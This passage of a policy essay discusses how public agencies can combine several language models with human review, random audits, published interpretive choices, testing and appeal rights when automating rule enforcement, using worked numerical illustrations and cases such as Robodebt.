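An agency that uses language models can ask several of them about each case and send the ones they disagree on to a person. For example, suppose five models each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each model is wrong in 10% of them, independently of the others. If at least four agree, the agency accepts their answer. If they split three to two, a person decides. With five models, this rule sends a person every case where the entropy of the answers, the measure He and colleagues used, is at least 0.9 bits.

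The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that 50 of the 1,000 cases involve an unusual clause that all five models misread in the same way.

| Illustrative result (rounded averages) | Independent mistakes | 50 cases with a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to a person | 81 | 77 |
| Cases where the majority is wrong | 9 | 58 |
| Wrong answers sent to a person | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that nobody checks | Fewer than 1 | 50 |

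If mistakes are independent, the agency reviews about 8% of its cases, and these include nearly every wrong answer. The majority is already right in 73 of the 81 split cases, or 90%. A reviewer who is also right 90% of the time will change as many right answers to wrong ones as she corrects, so the agency pays for 81 reviews without reducing its errors. If she is right 95% of the time, about four errors remain instead of eight. The escalated cases are also likely to be the hardest, so she needs more time for them than for an average file.

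Under a stricter threshold that escalates every case with even one dissenting model, the agency has to review 410 cases, five times as many, and on average catches only half an additional error. Real models may disagree more often, and Kota's method would have sent more than half of the prediction market questions to people.

The method misses the shared mistake in all 50 cases, because the models agree and nobody reviews the cases. Arbel and Hoffman's test on hidden clauses suggests that this is a realistic danger.

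The agency can look for shared mistakes by also sending human reviewers a random sample of the cases it would otherwise accept. In the illustration, a sample of 50 has about a 94% chance of including at least one of the misread clauses. The reviewer should decide before seeing the models' answer, or she may simply agree with it. When she finds a misread clause, the agency can search its files for the others.

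If models keep disagreeing about the same rule, its author should consider rewriting it. If the author left the rule vague on purpose, someone has to choose between the readings, and the reviewer needs the authority to do that, not just the ability to ask another model.

### What should an agency do before and after it enforces a rule?

An agency that publishes its code should also publish its interpretive choices in ordinary language. For a program that enforces speed limits, these might include "one offence is one unbroken run above the limit", "we allow 5 mph over the limit" and "the sensor takes one reading a second". A motorist can challenge any of these choices, and a judge can overrule them.

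Publishing rules makes some of them easier to evade. Drivers will learn that they can do 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, which matters little, but a list of the mismatches that trigger a fraud enquiry would help people who cheat. An agency could keep that list secret and still publish its definition of fraud, which people need to know to defend themselves.

Testing the program on past cases catches coding errors, but random samples can miss rare ones. If a mistake affects one case in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including an affected case, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases. Testers can do better by choosing awkward cases, such as an employee with no fixed department. Past decisions also contain the mistakes of the officials who made them, so somebody has to work out the right answers again. If that person shares the agency's misreading of the law,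 as might have happened with Robodebt, the test will not reveal it.

A right of appeal protects only people who use it. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 demands for an average of US$2,000, and 3,000 of them are false. If it collects the money first and only one in ten of those wrongly charged appeals successfully, it keeps US$5.4 million that nobody owed. If it instead has to gather evidence before collecting, at US$50 a case, the extra work costs US$500,000. The agency will also wait longer for the genuine debts, and some people will have spent the money by then. It also should not treat a failure to respond as proof, as Michigan did.

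A successful appeal normally helps only the person who brought it, but an encoded mistake such as Robodebt's affects everyone whose case has the same facts. A duty to repair similar cases would require an agency that loses such an appeal to find everyone else affected and correct the decisions in their cases without waiting for complaints. The agency would have to store the program version and data behind every decision, which costs money and creates privacy risks. It would also need a policy for people who gained from the error. For example, demanding repayment years later from the Colorado students who wrongly received food stamps would punish them for relying on the state's own decision.
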